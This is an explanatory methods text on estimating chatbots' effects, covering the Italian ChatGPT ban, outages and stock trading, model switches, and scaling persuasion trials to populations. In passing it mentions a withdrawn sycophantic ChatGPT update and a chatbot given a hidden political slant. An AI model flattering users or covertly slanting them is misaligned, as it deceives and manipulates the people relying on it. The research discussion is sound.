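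To allow for the kinds of search that tend to produce a summary, such as long ones and questions, Chapekis and colleagues fitted a model of roughly this form:

log(odds of a click) = a + b·A + c·Q + d·N + e·L + u

A is 1 if the page had an AI summary, Q is 1 if the search began with a question word, N is 1 if the search contained both a noun and a verb, and L is the number of words in the search. The last term, u, accounts for each person's own tendency to click, so the results don't simply reflect the habits of people who see more summaries. The full model also lets b vary with the type of search.

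For the simplest type of search, the estimate of b was −0.68, so the odds of a click were about half as high when a summary appeared (e^−0.68 ≈ 0.51). The unadjusted percentages give almost the same ratio, 0.49. The gap was somewhat smaller for longer searches.

The adjusted gap is still an association, and Chapekis and colleagues make no causal claim. For example, the searches "Australia capital" and "Australia visa" both have two words and neither is a question, so the model treats them as alike. But someone making the first search needs only one word, while someone making the second probably needs to visit a website. If Google shows summaries more often for searches like the first, people will click less on pages with summaries even if the summaries have no effect. Adding more variables would help only if they captured what people were looking for.

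The researchers collected the result pages on April 10 and 11, up to six weeks after people had seen them, so some pages may have gained or lost a summary by then. If these changes were random, they would make the gap look smaller than it was.

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested the effect with an experiment. They recruited people who used Google on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid AI summaries for two weeks without leaving a gap on the page. Over 95% of participants noticed no change or weren't sure. The table shows the average number of clicks on ordinary links per search.

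| | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for which Google produced a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Other searches | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The top row shows the causal effect, a drop of about 0.23 clicks per search. A researcher with only the first group's browsing records would have compared 0.38 with 0.63 and estimated a drop of 0.25. The difference between the two estimates, only about 0.02 clicks, is selection bias. The bias was larger for the share of searches without a click, which rose by 22 percentage points in the simple comparison and 18 in the experiment. Agarwal and Sen later revised the drop in clicks from 38% in the first draft to 39.8%.

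The simple comparison was nearly right about clicks on search results, but Phang and colleagues' simple comparison of voice and text was probably quite misleading. A researcher could not have told from the logs alone which comparison was misleading. The experiment doesn't confirm the exact size of the gap in the 2025 panel, because its participants came from a paid survey site and saw summaries for 42% of searches, compared with 18% in the panel. Neither study measured what people believed after reading a summary.

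Browsing records can provide stronger evidence when people's access to an AI tool changes during the period the records cover. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) compares households that gained access to ChatGPT's web search when it opened to all users with households that used Gemini, to allow for other changes in how AI users were searching at the time. ChatGPT use rose. Ordinary searches did not detectably fall, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a decline. The comparison assumes that, without the new feature, both groups' searching would have changed in the same way.

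## Bans, outages and model changes as natural experiments

Bans, outages and model changes alter people's access to chatbots, but nobody assigns people to groups at random. Researchers therefore need another way to estimate what would have happened without the event.

### Comparing one change with another

On March 31, 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority found that the service violated privacy law. OpenAI restored access on April 28, after adding age checks and letting people object to the use of their data in training. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) points out that the regulator acted over privacy rather than economics and gave no warning, so Italians had little chance to prepare.

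Comparing Italians before and during the ban would mix its effect with everything else that changed in April, such as the approach of Easter. Comparing Italians with French people during the ban would mix it with lasting differences between the two countries. A method called difference-in-differences removes both problems by comparing changes:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

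Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, applied this to GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. One of their outcomes was whether a developer published a "release", a version of a program that other people can install. Among developers who listed an employer or other organization, the daily share publishing a release fell by about 1.0 percentage point in Italy between the Monday and Tuesday before the ban and the same two days after it began. In Austria and France, the share rose by 0.2 points. The estimated effect is therefore

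(−1.0) − (+0.2) = −1.2 percentage points

This relies on the parallel-trends assumption, that without the ban the Italian share would also have risen by 0.2 points. The countries' shares can start at different levels, but without the ban they would have to change by the same amount. If the Italian share would have fallen by 0.5 points anyway, the ban's true effect was only −0.5 points.

Researchers can check whether the countries followed similar trends before the ban, but not whether they would have continued to without it. Adding more developers doesn't help much, because only one country had a ban, and anything else that happened in Italy that week would affect thousands of Italian developers at once.

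### A drop of 50%, and what it referred to

About 2.4% of these developers published a release on an average day, so a fall of 1.2 percentage points cut the rate in half. Kreitmeir and Raschky summarized this as a drop of around 50% in the output of Italian developers during the first two business days. But the total number of actions these developers took on GitHub did not detectably change, and neither did two other measures of output. The effect on releases was gone by the third business day, and developers who listed no organization showed no detectable effect on any measure.

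The estimate is also very imprecise, with an interval from about −2.2 to −0.2 points, a drop of roughly 90% to 10% of the average. The main table has 16 estimates of the ban's effect, covering four outcomes, two kinds of developer and two periods, and only this one is significant. If the ban had no effect, about one of 16 tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance. In the paper's favor, releases were the authors' preferred measure.

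A 50% drop is hard to believe for another reason. Suppose a third of these developers used ChatGPT and published releases as often as everyone else. Even if the ban had stopped all those users from publishing, releases would have fallen by only a third.

Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that developers had lost time getting around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs) rose in Italy, as did use of the Tor network. Both can hide a user's location. The lost time explains how a ban could disrupt work for two days, but this explanation applies only to people who wanted to use ChatGPT.

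### The same ban, with the opposite result for beginners

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced their first paper with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which found no significant overall effect of the ban on output. Less experienced developers produced more, and higher-quality, work during the ban. Experienced developers' output did not detectably change, though they closed fewer "issues" (reports of bugs and other things to fix).

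*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban over 16 weeks and found that output fell, most of all among beginners.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | About 8,000 | About 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Part of the ban covered | First 2 working days | First 4 working days | All 4 weeks |
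| Outcome | Publishing a release that day | Any productive action that day | Number of projects created, code changes and proposed changes |
| Overall effect | −1.2 points, from 2.4% (developers with an organization) | +0.6 points, from 23% (not significant) | −6.4% |
| Effect on less experienced developers (newer accounts) | Not significant | +1.9 points, from 23% | −15.2% |

Kreitmeir and Raschky's two papers contradict each other less than their summaries suggest. Neither found a detectable change in overall activity. The first paper's summary describes releases, while the second paper's main results combine many kinds of action. The first paper, from 2023, has mixed evidence on experience. The drop in releases was significant among developers with older accounts but not among those with newer ones, which fits the second paper's finding that beginners were not harmed. But the drop was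 also significant among developers with 15 followers or fewer, who may be less skilled, and not among those with more.

The contrast in output between beginners and experienced developers is weaker than it looks. Output rose by 1.9 points among beginners and fell by 0.8 among experienced developers, but the interval for the 2.7-point difference runs from about −0.2 to 5.7, which includes zero. The evidence is stronger for quality, which the researchers measured by how often project owners accepted a developer's proposed changes. They suggest that ChatGPT gave beginners faulty code that they couldn't easily correct, but allow that it may simply have distracted them.

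Bonabi and colleagues estimate that output was already 7.9% lower in the first week of the ban, the week that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. This casts doubt on Bonabi and colleagues' explanation that the two papers disagree because Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at only a few days.

The choice of outcome might explain more. Suppose a beginner makes ten changes to her code on Monday and none on Tuesday with ChatGPT, and four on each day without it. Losing ChatGPT raises her active days from one to two while her total output falls from ten changes to eight. But Kreitmeir and Raschky got similar results when they counted actions, so the choice of outcome can't be the whole explanation. The two papers also define beginners differently, as roughly the newer half of accounts in one and the newest quarter in the other. The effect on beginners remains uncertain.

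### Was Italy already drifting?

To check for parallel trends, Bonabi and colleagues estimated the gap between Italy and the control countries in each of the eight weeks before the ban. The gap in the first seven weeks never differed significantly from the gap in the last. However, Italy's relative output was about 6% higher at the start of those eight weeks than at the end, and a straight line through the weekly estimates falls by about 1% a week. The middle of the ban came six weeks after the middle of those eight weeks, so this drift alone could produce a fall of about 6%, nearly the whole estimated effect.

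Output returned to about its earlier level when ChatGPT came back after the ban. This is evidence against a steady decline, which would have continued. The recovery is better evidence for an effect of the ban than the test of the earlier weeks, which could easily miss a drift this small.

Bonabi and colleagues also report that access to ChatGPT raised knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6%, but the design supports this result less well. The figure compares the four weeks after the ban with the weeks before it, and Italians had ChatGPT in both periods. Knowledge sharing did not change significantly during the ban.

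All these figures are averages over everyone in Italy, including developers who never used ChatGPT and those who got around the ban. If 30% of developers stopped using it, an average fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of about 21% among them. Nobody recorded how many stopped, so researchers can't do the division that an instrumental-variables estimate requires.

The ban also affected share prices. Bertomeu and colleagues compared Italian companies with similar companies elsewhere in Europe and found that Italian firms whose work ChatGPT could do or assist lost about 9% of their value relative to less exposed ones. The same firms showed no such relative loss when the rating agency Moody's cut its outlook for Italy in 2022. But prices didn't recover noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which suggests that investors were reacting partly to the prospect of future regulation. The researchers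 measured an effect on work more directly by comparing financial analysts. During the ban, analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than analysts abroad who covered the same Italian company.

### Outages and the stock market

Chatbot outages last only a few minutes or hours, but they happen repeatedly and at different times of day, so one unusual week affects the results less than it would in a study of a single ban. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that stock trading in the United States fell during ChatGPT outages, and fell more for companies that had just released news.

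Researchers at SMU studied eight ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023, which lasted about two hours on average. *Generative AI and the stock market*, an SMU article by Chong, reports that trading volume fell by roughly 10%, while another SMU article says roughly 6%. The fall appeared only about 30 minutes into an outage, which makes sense if investors use ChatGPT to interpret news rather than to place orders. It was larger among institutions than among individual investors.

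*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) looks at individual investors during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. It compares trading in each stock during an outage with trading in the same five-minute slots on the previous five trading days. An outage from 1:00 to 2:00 on a Thursday, for example, would be compared with the same hour on Wednesday, Tuesday and the three trading days before that. This accounts for the usual pattern of trading within a day. It also replaces the parallel-trends assumption with a similar one, that Thursday's trading would have resembled trading on the previous days if there had been no outage.

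Individual investors' trading volume fell by 5.6%, with an interval from about 1% to 10%. The interval is wide even though the data contain more than 1.5 million observations of 2,340 stocks. Every stock goes through the same 21 outages, so adding stocks makes the estimate only a little more certain.

### Placebo tests

To check such results, researchers repeat the analysis where the true effect should be zero. If this placebo test also finds an effect, something other than the event is probably producing it. Kreitmeir and Raschky ran two placebo tests for the Italian ban. In one, they pretended that the ban had started a week early, and in the other, they compared the same countries in the week before Easter 2022. Neither test showed the pattern they had found during the ban, so the approach of Easter is an unlikely explanation.

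As a placebo test, Xiaoxue He pretended that each outage had happened one day earlier. The result was not significant, but not clearly zero either. For the number of trades, the placebo estimate was 1.64 standard errors below zero, compared with 2.40 for the real outages. If the standard errors were similar, the placebo estimate was about two-thirds the size of the real one.

Researchers could learn more by inventing 1,000 sets of 21 outages, at random dates but the same times of day as the real ones, and estimating the effect for each set. If only 10 of the 1,000 sets showed a drop as large as the real one, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but if 150 did, chance could plausibly explain it.

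### Busy chatbots may fail more often

Outages resemble random assignment only if they happen for reasons unrelated to what people are doing, but a chatbot may fail because too many people are using it. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports an analysis of Downdetector complaints about four AI apps in the United States. The number of days with more than ten times an app's usual complaints rose from 6 in early 2025 to 51 in early 2026, as adoption grew and workloads became heavier.

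Suppose surprising economic news leads so many investors to use ChatGPT that it goes down. The news alone would raise trading by 8%, but losing ChatGPT lowers it by 6 percentage points. A researcher who compared trading during the outage with trading on quieter days would find a 2% rise and might conclude that the outage encouraged trading. Identifying outages by counting complaints would make this error worse, because a failure produces more complaints at a busy hour than at night.

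Xiaoxue He used OpenAI's incident reports and could identify a cause for 11 of the 21 outages. These causes included software bugs, database problems and a power failure at a data center, none of which has an obvious connection to share prices. Leaving out companies with news that day, or the four outages that coincided with major economic announcements, barely changed the result. These checks make a link between the outages and the news less likely. However, the other ten causes are unknown, and a surge in use unrelated to scheduled news could still have contributed to some of the outages.

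A power failure that takes ChatGPT offline could take down other services too, and investors whose trading app has stopped working will trade less whether or not they use ChatGPT. Cheng, Lin and Zhao searched news reports and found no other service failures at the times of the ChatGPT outages they studied.

### Switching to another chatbot

People who lose ChatGPT can turn to a rival, so an outage measures the effect of losing one chatbot while others still work. If half of the investors who use ChatGPT immediately switched to Claude and got equally useful answers, trading would fall about half as much as it would if every chatbot failed.

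During the Italian ban, switching was harder. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues found that Bard did not reach Europe until July 2023 and Claude not until May 2024. Developers could still use GitHub Copilot, which completes code. Bonabi and colleagues estimated a fall of 5.2% in projects whose programming languages Copilot supported and 8.5% in other projects. Some switching to Copilot would produce this gap, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

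In a March 2026 paper, Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic study how share prices respond to news during outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to LeCompte, in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, they separate severe outages at one provider from outages at several. If users switch to another chatbot when one fails, and this hides much of the effect, losing several at once should have a larger effect than losing one.

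Outages at different chatbots do sometimes overlap. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) records problems at ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on September 3, 2026. Ticong (2026) notes in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that a second provider helps little when several fail at once. Researchers also need to know why the outages overlapped. A shared network fault might also affect news sites and trading apps, while a large outage at one chatbot might send its users to the others and overload them.

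### Inferring beliefs from trades

Exchanges record every trade, and GitHub records every public change to a program, but researchers have a record of people's beliefs only if someone asked about them. After a surprise event, a survey team can't go back and measure what people believed the day before.

Regular opinion polls might detect the effect of a ban, but only with very large samples. If a fifth of Italians used ChatGPT, and losing it changed the share of users who held some belief by 5 percentage points, the national share would change by 1 point. To have an 80% chance of detecting this change, researchers would need about 78,000 people in each of four polls, one before and one during the ban in both Italy and a control country.

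Researchers sometimes infer beliefs from behavior. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT is a "belief homogenizer", meaning it makes investors think alike. Three measures of disagreement, all calculated from how much people traded, rose during ChatGPT outages. Stock prices also moved together less. Within industries, the strongest common pattern explained 14.1% of price movements during outages and 20.8% at other times.

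None of this measures what investors believed. Two people who agree about a company may trade differently because one needs cash, and prices could move together less because the outages came on days with less market-wide news. A more direct test is whether individual investors were mostly on the same side, buying or selling. If ChatGPT made them act alike, their trades should have become less one-sided during outages. They did not change significantly in this respect, although the balance between buying and selling fluctuated more.

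The same trading behavior can also fit different beliefs. In both outage studies, trades moved prices less when ChatGPT was down, and prices were less volatile. Cheng, Lin and Zhao take this as a sign that fewer well-informed people were trading, and they find that trading with ChatGPT makes prices more informative in the long run. Xiaoxue He thinks fewer people were overreacting together. Another outage study, *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*, finds that prices took longer to reflect information during outages, which fits Cheng, Lin and Zhao's interpretation better. Asking investors what they expected from a stock, and why, would test the two explanations more directly than collecting more trading data.

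### When a new model arrives

Chat logs contain people's own words, so they are more direct evidence of beliefs than trades are. The logs also continue when a company replaces one model with another. Everyone gets the new model at once, so there is no control group, and researchers instead compare people's messages from before and after the switch.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) used this approach to test whether chatbots narrow the range of people's ideas. They were concerned about a feedback loop in which a model learns opinions from people and repeats them to its users, who take this as independent confirmation and become more confident. The next model then learns from those users.

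They describe the loop with a mathematical model of one AI and N − 1 people who are all trying to estimate the same number. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂. The group becomes permanently confident in a wrong answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The result depends on people counting their own opinions again each time the AI repeats them, and in the basic model they never talk to each other. The model shows how such a loop could work, but data are needed to tell whether it is happening.

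For data, Qiu and colleagues turned to WildChat, with about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over a year. They had a model extract the concepts in the messages and arranged these in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Then they focused on the 2.5% most closely tied to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is

D = 1 − log(average of N / n) / log N

N is now the number of concepts in the whole tree, and n is the number on the smallest branch that contains two concepts drawn at random from people's messages. If the two usually have nothing in common, that branch is the whole tree, so N / n is 1 and D is 1. If all the messages are about one concept, D is 0. In a tree of a million concepts, D is 0.5 if the two typically share a branch of a thousand.

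Diversity may rise or fall over a year for many reasons, so Qiu and colleagues looked for a bend in the trend on the date when the site switched models. In simplified form, this means fitting

diversity = a + b·t + c·k + error

Here t is the date and k is the number of days since the switch, or zero before it. If diversity was falling by 1 unit a month and then starts falling by 3, c is −2 units a month. The reasoning is that other influences, such as a gradual change in who uses the site, should change the trend slowly rather than on one day.

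On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches the researchers could study. Other measures gave less consistent results. At the last GPT-3.5 switch, only two of six turned significantly downward, and one turned upward. Over the whole year, the diversity of value-related concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5.

Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users, so that a change in who used the site couldn't explain the result. All six measures fell after the switches, but only two of the drops were significant. The measures overlap heavily, so six drops are much weaker evidence than six separate studies would be.

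### What else changed that day?

Comparing data from before and after a model switch isolates the effect of the new model only if nothing else that matters changed at about the same time. A site might redesign its home page when it adds a model, or the switch might fall at the start of a university term, when thousands of students begin asking about the same set texts. People may also try a new model on the same few test questions, although this should fade within days or weeks. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why diversity fell, and describe the result as early-stage evidence.

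Placebo dates would help here too. If the trend bends just as sharply on many ordinary days, three bends at model switches aren't surprising. But even a clear effect of the switch wouldn't establish a feedback loop, because a new version may also write longer answers, refuse more questions or be better at code, and people will change what they ask in response. People's messages can also become less varied without their beliefs narrowing, for example when someone starts using ChatGPT only for tax questions.

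The public reacted unusually strongly to GPT-4o's withdrawal. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, then restored GPT-4o for paying users after protests. On January 29, 2026, it announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) cites that announcement, among others. The withdrawal of the sycophantic update in April 2025 was a separate event.

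*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) treats the August switch as a natural experiment and compares Japanese and English posts from the first 48 hours. Japanese posts turned to expressions of loss more quickly. Both groups had lost the same model, so the comparison shows how their reactions differed, not the effect of losing it. Posts also come from people who felt strongly enough to write. Users quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) complain of lost creativity, wasted effort and having no choice, but nobody knows how many others barely noticed the change.

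*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tests the models instead of their users. According to the paper, people called GPT-4o's successors cold and robotic, but no one had measured whether they were. Such tests can show how the replies changed, but not how the change affected people.

The partial restoration offered a better comparison because only paying users got GPT-4o back. With surveys from before and after, researchers could have compared how much loneliness changed among paying and free users. This method, called difference-in-differences, works even if the groups differ in many ways, as long as their loneliness would have changed by the same amount without the difference in access.

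OpenAI's announcement in January gave researchers some time to run a first survey before the company withdrew the model. Users had the same time to say goodbye or try another chatbot, so some of the effect may have come before the withdrawal. An unannounced change avoids this problem but leaves no time for a first survey. Only a survey already running, with the same people answering every week or so, would work for both kinds of change.

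### A few hours without a tool used for years

During an outage, people keep what they have already learned from a chatbot. Suppose each week of use moves a user's opinion by 2 points, and 80% of any shift survives from one week to the next. After a year or more, the shift levels off at 10 points, where the user loses 2 points a week and gains 2. An outage of a few hours would barely change the user's opinion. Even after a four-week ban, about 4 of the 10 points would remain, so a before-and-after comparison would show a drop of only about 6 points.

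For work, a short interruption can have the opposite bias. A developer who loses ChatGPT on Monday may waste the morning looking for a way around the ban, but by the following week she may have found another tool or asked a colleague. Measuring only the first two days would then overstate her long-run loss.

For both kinds of outcome, outage studies also can't show what years of chatbot use have done to people. Researchers compare long-time users who have lost access with similar users who still have it, but to measure the effect of those years they would need to compare users with people who never started. If three years of relying on ChatGPT have made a programmer worse at writing code on her own, she will get very little done during an outage, and researchers will count the drop in her output as a benefit of ChatGPT.

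## From an average effect to a population

About half of American adults use chatbots, and one openly persuasive conversation in Velez and colleagues' trial shifted answers about an economic policy by 21 percentage points. Multiplying the two figures would correctly estimate the shift in national opinion, at about 10 points, only if every user had such a conversation, reacted like the trial's participants and kept the new opinion, and if nobody influenced anyone else afterwards.

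A better estimate gives each of these conditions its own term:

change in the population = share exposed × effect on those exposed × persistence + spillovers

The table applies this to open and stealth persuasion.

| | One openly persuasive conversation | A chatbot with a hidden slant |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on people exposed | 21 points (trial) | 1 point (trial) |
| Share of adults exposed | 1% (assumed) | 30% (assumed) |
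| Persistence | 40% (roughly the levers study's figure after a month) | 100% (assumed, because people keep using the chatbot) |
| Spillovers | None (assumed) | None (assumed) |
| Change in the population | 0.08 points | 0.30 points |

Among roughly 260 million American adults, that is about 220,000 people for the open conversation and 780,000 for the hidden slant.

The chatbot with the hidden slant has the larger population effect only because the calculation assumes it reaches more people. If the open conversation reached 4% of adults instead of 1%, it would move the population by 0.34 points, more than the slanted chatbot does. If only 5% of adults used the slanted chatbot, its effect would fall to 0.05 points. The trial's estimate for the hidden slant is also compatible with no effect, in which case the last figure in the right-hand column would be zero.

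The share exposed and the effect have to describe the same group of people. The 1-point stealth effect is an average over everyone who used the slanted chatbot, including people who never mentioned the policy, so the matching share is the proportion of the population that uses such a chatbot. Multiplying by the smaller share who discuss economic policy with it would count the rarity of those conversations twice.

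### Receiving a message and accepting it

A voter has to receive a political message before accepting or rejecting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates both steps and compares chatbots with campaign advertising.

To measure acceptance, the researchers randomly assigned 5,198 people to chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watch a three-minute video of a teacher, or watch an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, but the effect fell to about 5 points five weeks later. In a second experiment, on three issues, real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds were about as persuasive as a chatbot.

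In the first experiment, about 38% of the effect remained on the tuition question, but 57% remained on an average of three related questions. A population estimate should therefore use the effect and persistence measured on the same outcome.

To measure exposure, the team paid for advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat, and counted how many did. They also worked out the cost of conversations on Prolific.

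| Way of reaching people | Cost per viewer or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Meta ad inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Meta ad offering $1 for a chat | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

Chatbots look cheaper here because Chen, Kalla and colleagues assumed that ads keep only 1% of their survey effect in daily life, but left the chatbot's effect at full size. They discounted the ads because people ignore ads in daily life that they would watch in a survey. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked, and the median was 14%.

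With the median answer, ads would cost about $7 per person persuaded. Ads become cheaper than every chatbot option once they keep more than about 2% of their survey effect. The survey effect of conversations should arguably be discounted less, since someone who types replies is paying attention. But the team counted anyone who sent at least one message as having a conversation, and their transcripts suggest that people recruited through Meta were less engaged or harder to persuade than those on Prolific. "Persuaded" also refers to supporting a policy, which may not change anyone's vote.

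Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering money, only 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million adults would persuade about 57,000 of them, or 0.04%. Chen, Kalla and colleagues conclude that ordinary ads are easier to scale, but at their assumed effect of 0.05 percentage points, a YouTube ad persuades almost the same share of the people it reaches. Using the median expert's figure would raise the YouTube ad's effect to 0.7 percentage points and make their conclusion much stronger.

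Newer models have improved the acceptance step. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed campaign ads. On in-state tuition, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for an ad. The gap is more than four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

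However, that is the paper's only randomized comparison with an ad. A technical fault replaced the minimum-wage ad with a blank page, so the researchers used an estimate from the 2025 study instead. Their second experiment had no ad group. The direct evidence covers one ad on one issue, measured right after people saw it.

Making a chatbot more persuasive doesn't by itself attract more people to it. If 0.9% of people who see an invitation to chat accept it, and the chat initially moves them by 20.3 points, and 38% of that effect persists, the average lasting effect across everyone who saw the invitation would be 0.07 points.

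### Is exposure the bottleneck?

Some researchers think chatbots won't change public opinion much because it is hard to get people's attention. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI persuades in studies because participants have already agreed to listen. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that being persuasive is easier than getting attention. Hackenburg and colleagues expressed a similar doubt about their own levers study.

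The best evidence for this view is the low response rate. Tadepalli cites CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), which describes a campaign that used chatbots to text voters before the 2026 US midterm elections. Of the targeted voters, 1.7% responded, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Even if everyone who responded had moved by 21 points and kept 40% of the change, the lasting change would have averaged 0.14 points across all targeted voters.

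Tadepalli's argument from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. If the ads had worked, he argues, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. A polling error that large would hide an effect of a few tenths of a point. The polls would also already include anyone the ads had persuaded before the pollster called. The argument also concerns AI-generated ads rather than conversations with chatbots.

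He also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five in OpenAI's first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. This fits the view that finding an audience is hard, although a report on detected operations leaves out any that succeeded unnoticed.

People may also dislike being approached by a machine. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and Britain to judge a description of a political campaign contacting them. The descriptions randomly varied whether the contact came from a person or an AI, and whether it aimed to inform or persuade. People judged AI outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy, and said they would be more likely to avoid future campaign contact. But the AI label did not detectably lower their willingness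 to take part in the conversation, which is the outcome closest to exposure. Because participants only imagined the contact, the experiment can't show how many would have replied.

People who are more worried about the danger reply that exposure could come from chatbots already in use. Chen, Kalla and Le warn that someone who gained control of a widely used AI system could exploit users' reliance on it for political information. The low reply rate to campaign texts would not limit this kind of exposure, because these users are already asking chatbots questions. If 49% of adults used chatbots with the same slant, a 1-point effect on users would shift the population average by about 0.5 points. This argument is weak mainly because the 1-point effect is uncertain.

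Cheap outreach is a less convincing answer. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that hold personalized text conversations with thousands of voters at once. Low costs let a campaign text everybody, but they don't make a larger share of people reply, and voters who get such texts every day may reply less often.

Repeated use could make chatbots more persuasive if people come to trust them, as Chen, Kalla and colleagues expect. Whether small effects add up also depends on how fast they fade. Suppose a slanted chatbot adds 1 point every eight weeks, and 16% of any shift remains after eight weeks (equivalent to 40% remaining after each month). The total then levels off at 1 / (1 − 0.16), or about 1.2 points. If nothing faded, it would grow by 6.5 points a year. No trial has lasted long enough to show which case is closer to the truth.

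Small shifts can matter in a close election. In a two-candidate race with 5 million voters, moving 0.14% of them from one candidate to the other changes 7,000 votes and shifts the margin by 14,000. But the 0.14% is based on a 21-point effect that concerned a policy, and candidate preferences may be harder to change. AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* describes an experiment in which a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. Assuming the same reply rate and persistence, the average shift would be 0.03 points, and most people who move slightly on such a scale won't change their vote.

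A campaign could do better by finding the voters who are easiest to persuade. *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that the canvassing group Working America used early experiments to choose whom to visit. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition.

Current evidence suggests that the difficulty of reaching people seriously limits chatbots that have to approach strangers. That limit would not protect people from a slant in a chatbot they already use, and the size of the slant's effect is still too uncertain to call the risk small or large.

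### Letting some people choose

All these calculations apply a trial's average effect to people who would reply to a text or start a political chat on their own. Those people may react differently from everyone else. Let e be 1 for someone who would have the conversation and 0 for someone who wouldn't, and let t be the effect it would have on that person. The immediate effect on the population is then

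average of (e × t) = (average of e) × (average of t) + covariance of e and t

If the people who seek out political conversations are harder to persuade, the covariance between exposure and effect is negative, and the usual method of multiplying the average effect by exposure gives too large a result.

A choice-and-assignment experiment can measure this. Researchers randomly divide participants into three groups. They assign one group to the persuasive chat and another to a neutral activity, and let the third choose between the two. Write A₁, A₀ and C for the average outcomes of the chat, neutral and choice groups, and p for the share of the choice group who pick the chat. If people respond the same way to an activity whether they choose it or not, then

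effect on people who choose the chat = (C − A₀) / p

effect on people who don't = (A₁ − C) / (1 − p)

The formulas work because people who would avoid the chat do the neutral activity in both the choice group and the neutral group, so any difference between those groups comes from people who would choose the chat.

Suppose 61% of the chat group support a policy, as do 40% of the neutral group and 40.5% of the choice group, and that 10% of the choice group picked the chat. The average effect of the chat is 21 points, but the effect on people who would choose it is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 points. The effect on everyone else is 20.5 / 0.9, or about 23 points. When people can choose, the chatbot raises support by 0.5 points. Multiplying the average effect by the 10% who chose the chat would overestimate this at 2.1 points.

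This design needs a very large sample when few people choose the chat. With 2,000 people per group, the margin of error for C − A₀ would be about 3 points, and dividing by 0.1 raises it to 30 points. Researchers can get a more precise answer by asking participants their preference before assigning them at random, as Shi and colleagues did for emotional support. But people who say they would talk politics with a chatbot may never do it.

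Whether people choose a political chat also depends on the alternatives. A participant who picks it over a dull survey task might not pick it over dinner or a football match. A more realistic experiment would send real invitations to a random group of people, leave another group alone, and later survey both about the policy in what looks like an unrelated poll.

### Making the sample resemble the population

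Reweighting, which Costello and colleagues used to adjust for dropout, can also correct for differences between a study's participants and the population. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the participants.

| | Share of the study | Share of the population | Weight per person | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 70% | 45% | 0.64 | 4 points |
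| 50 and older | 30% | 55% | 1.83 | 10 points |

The study's average effect is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8 points. After reweighting, it is 0.45 × 4 + 0.55 × 10 = 7.3 points. Reweighting makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because it now relies heavily on the older participants. With these weights, 1,000 participants provide about as much information as 770 unweighted participants would.

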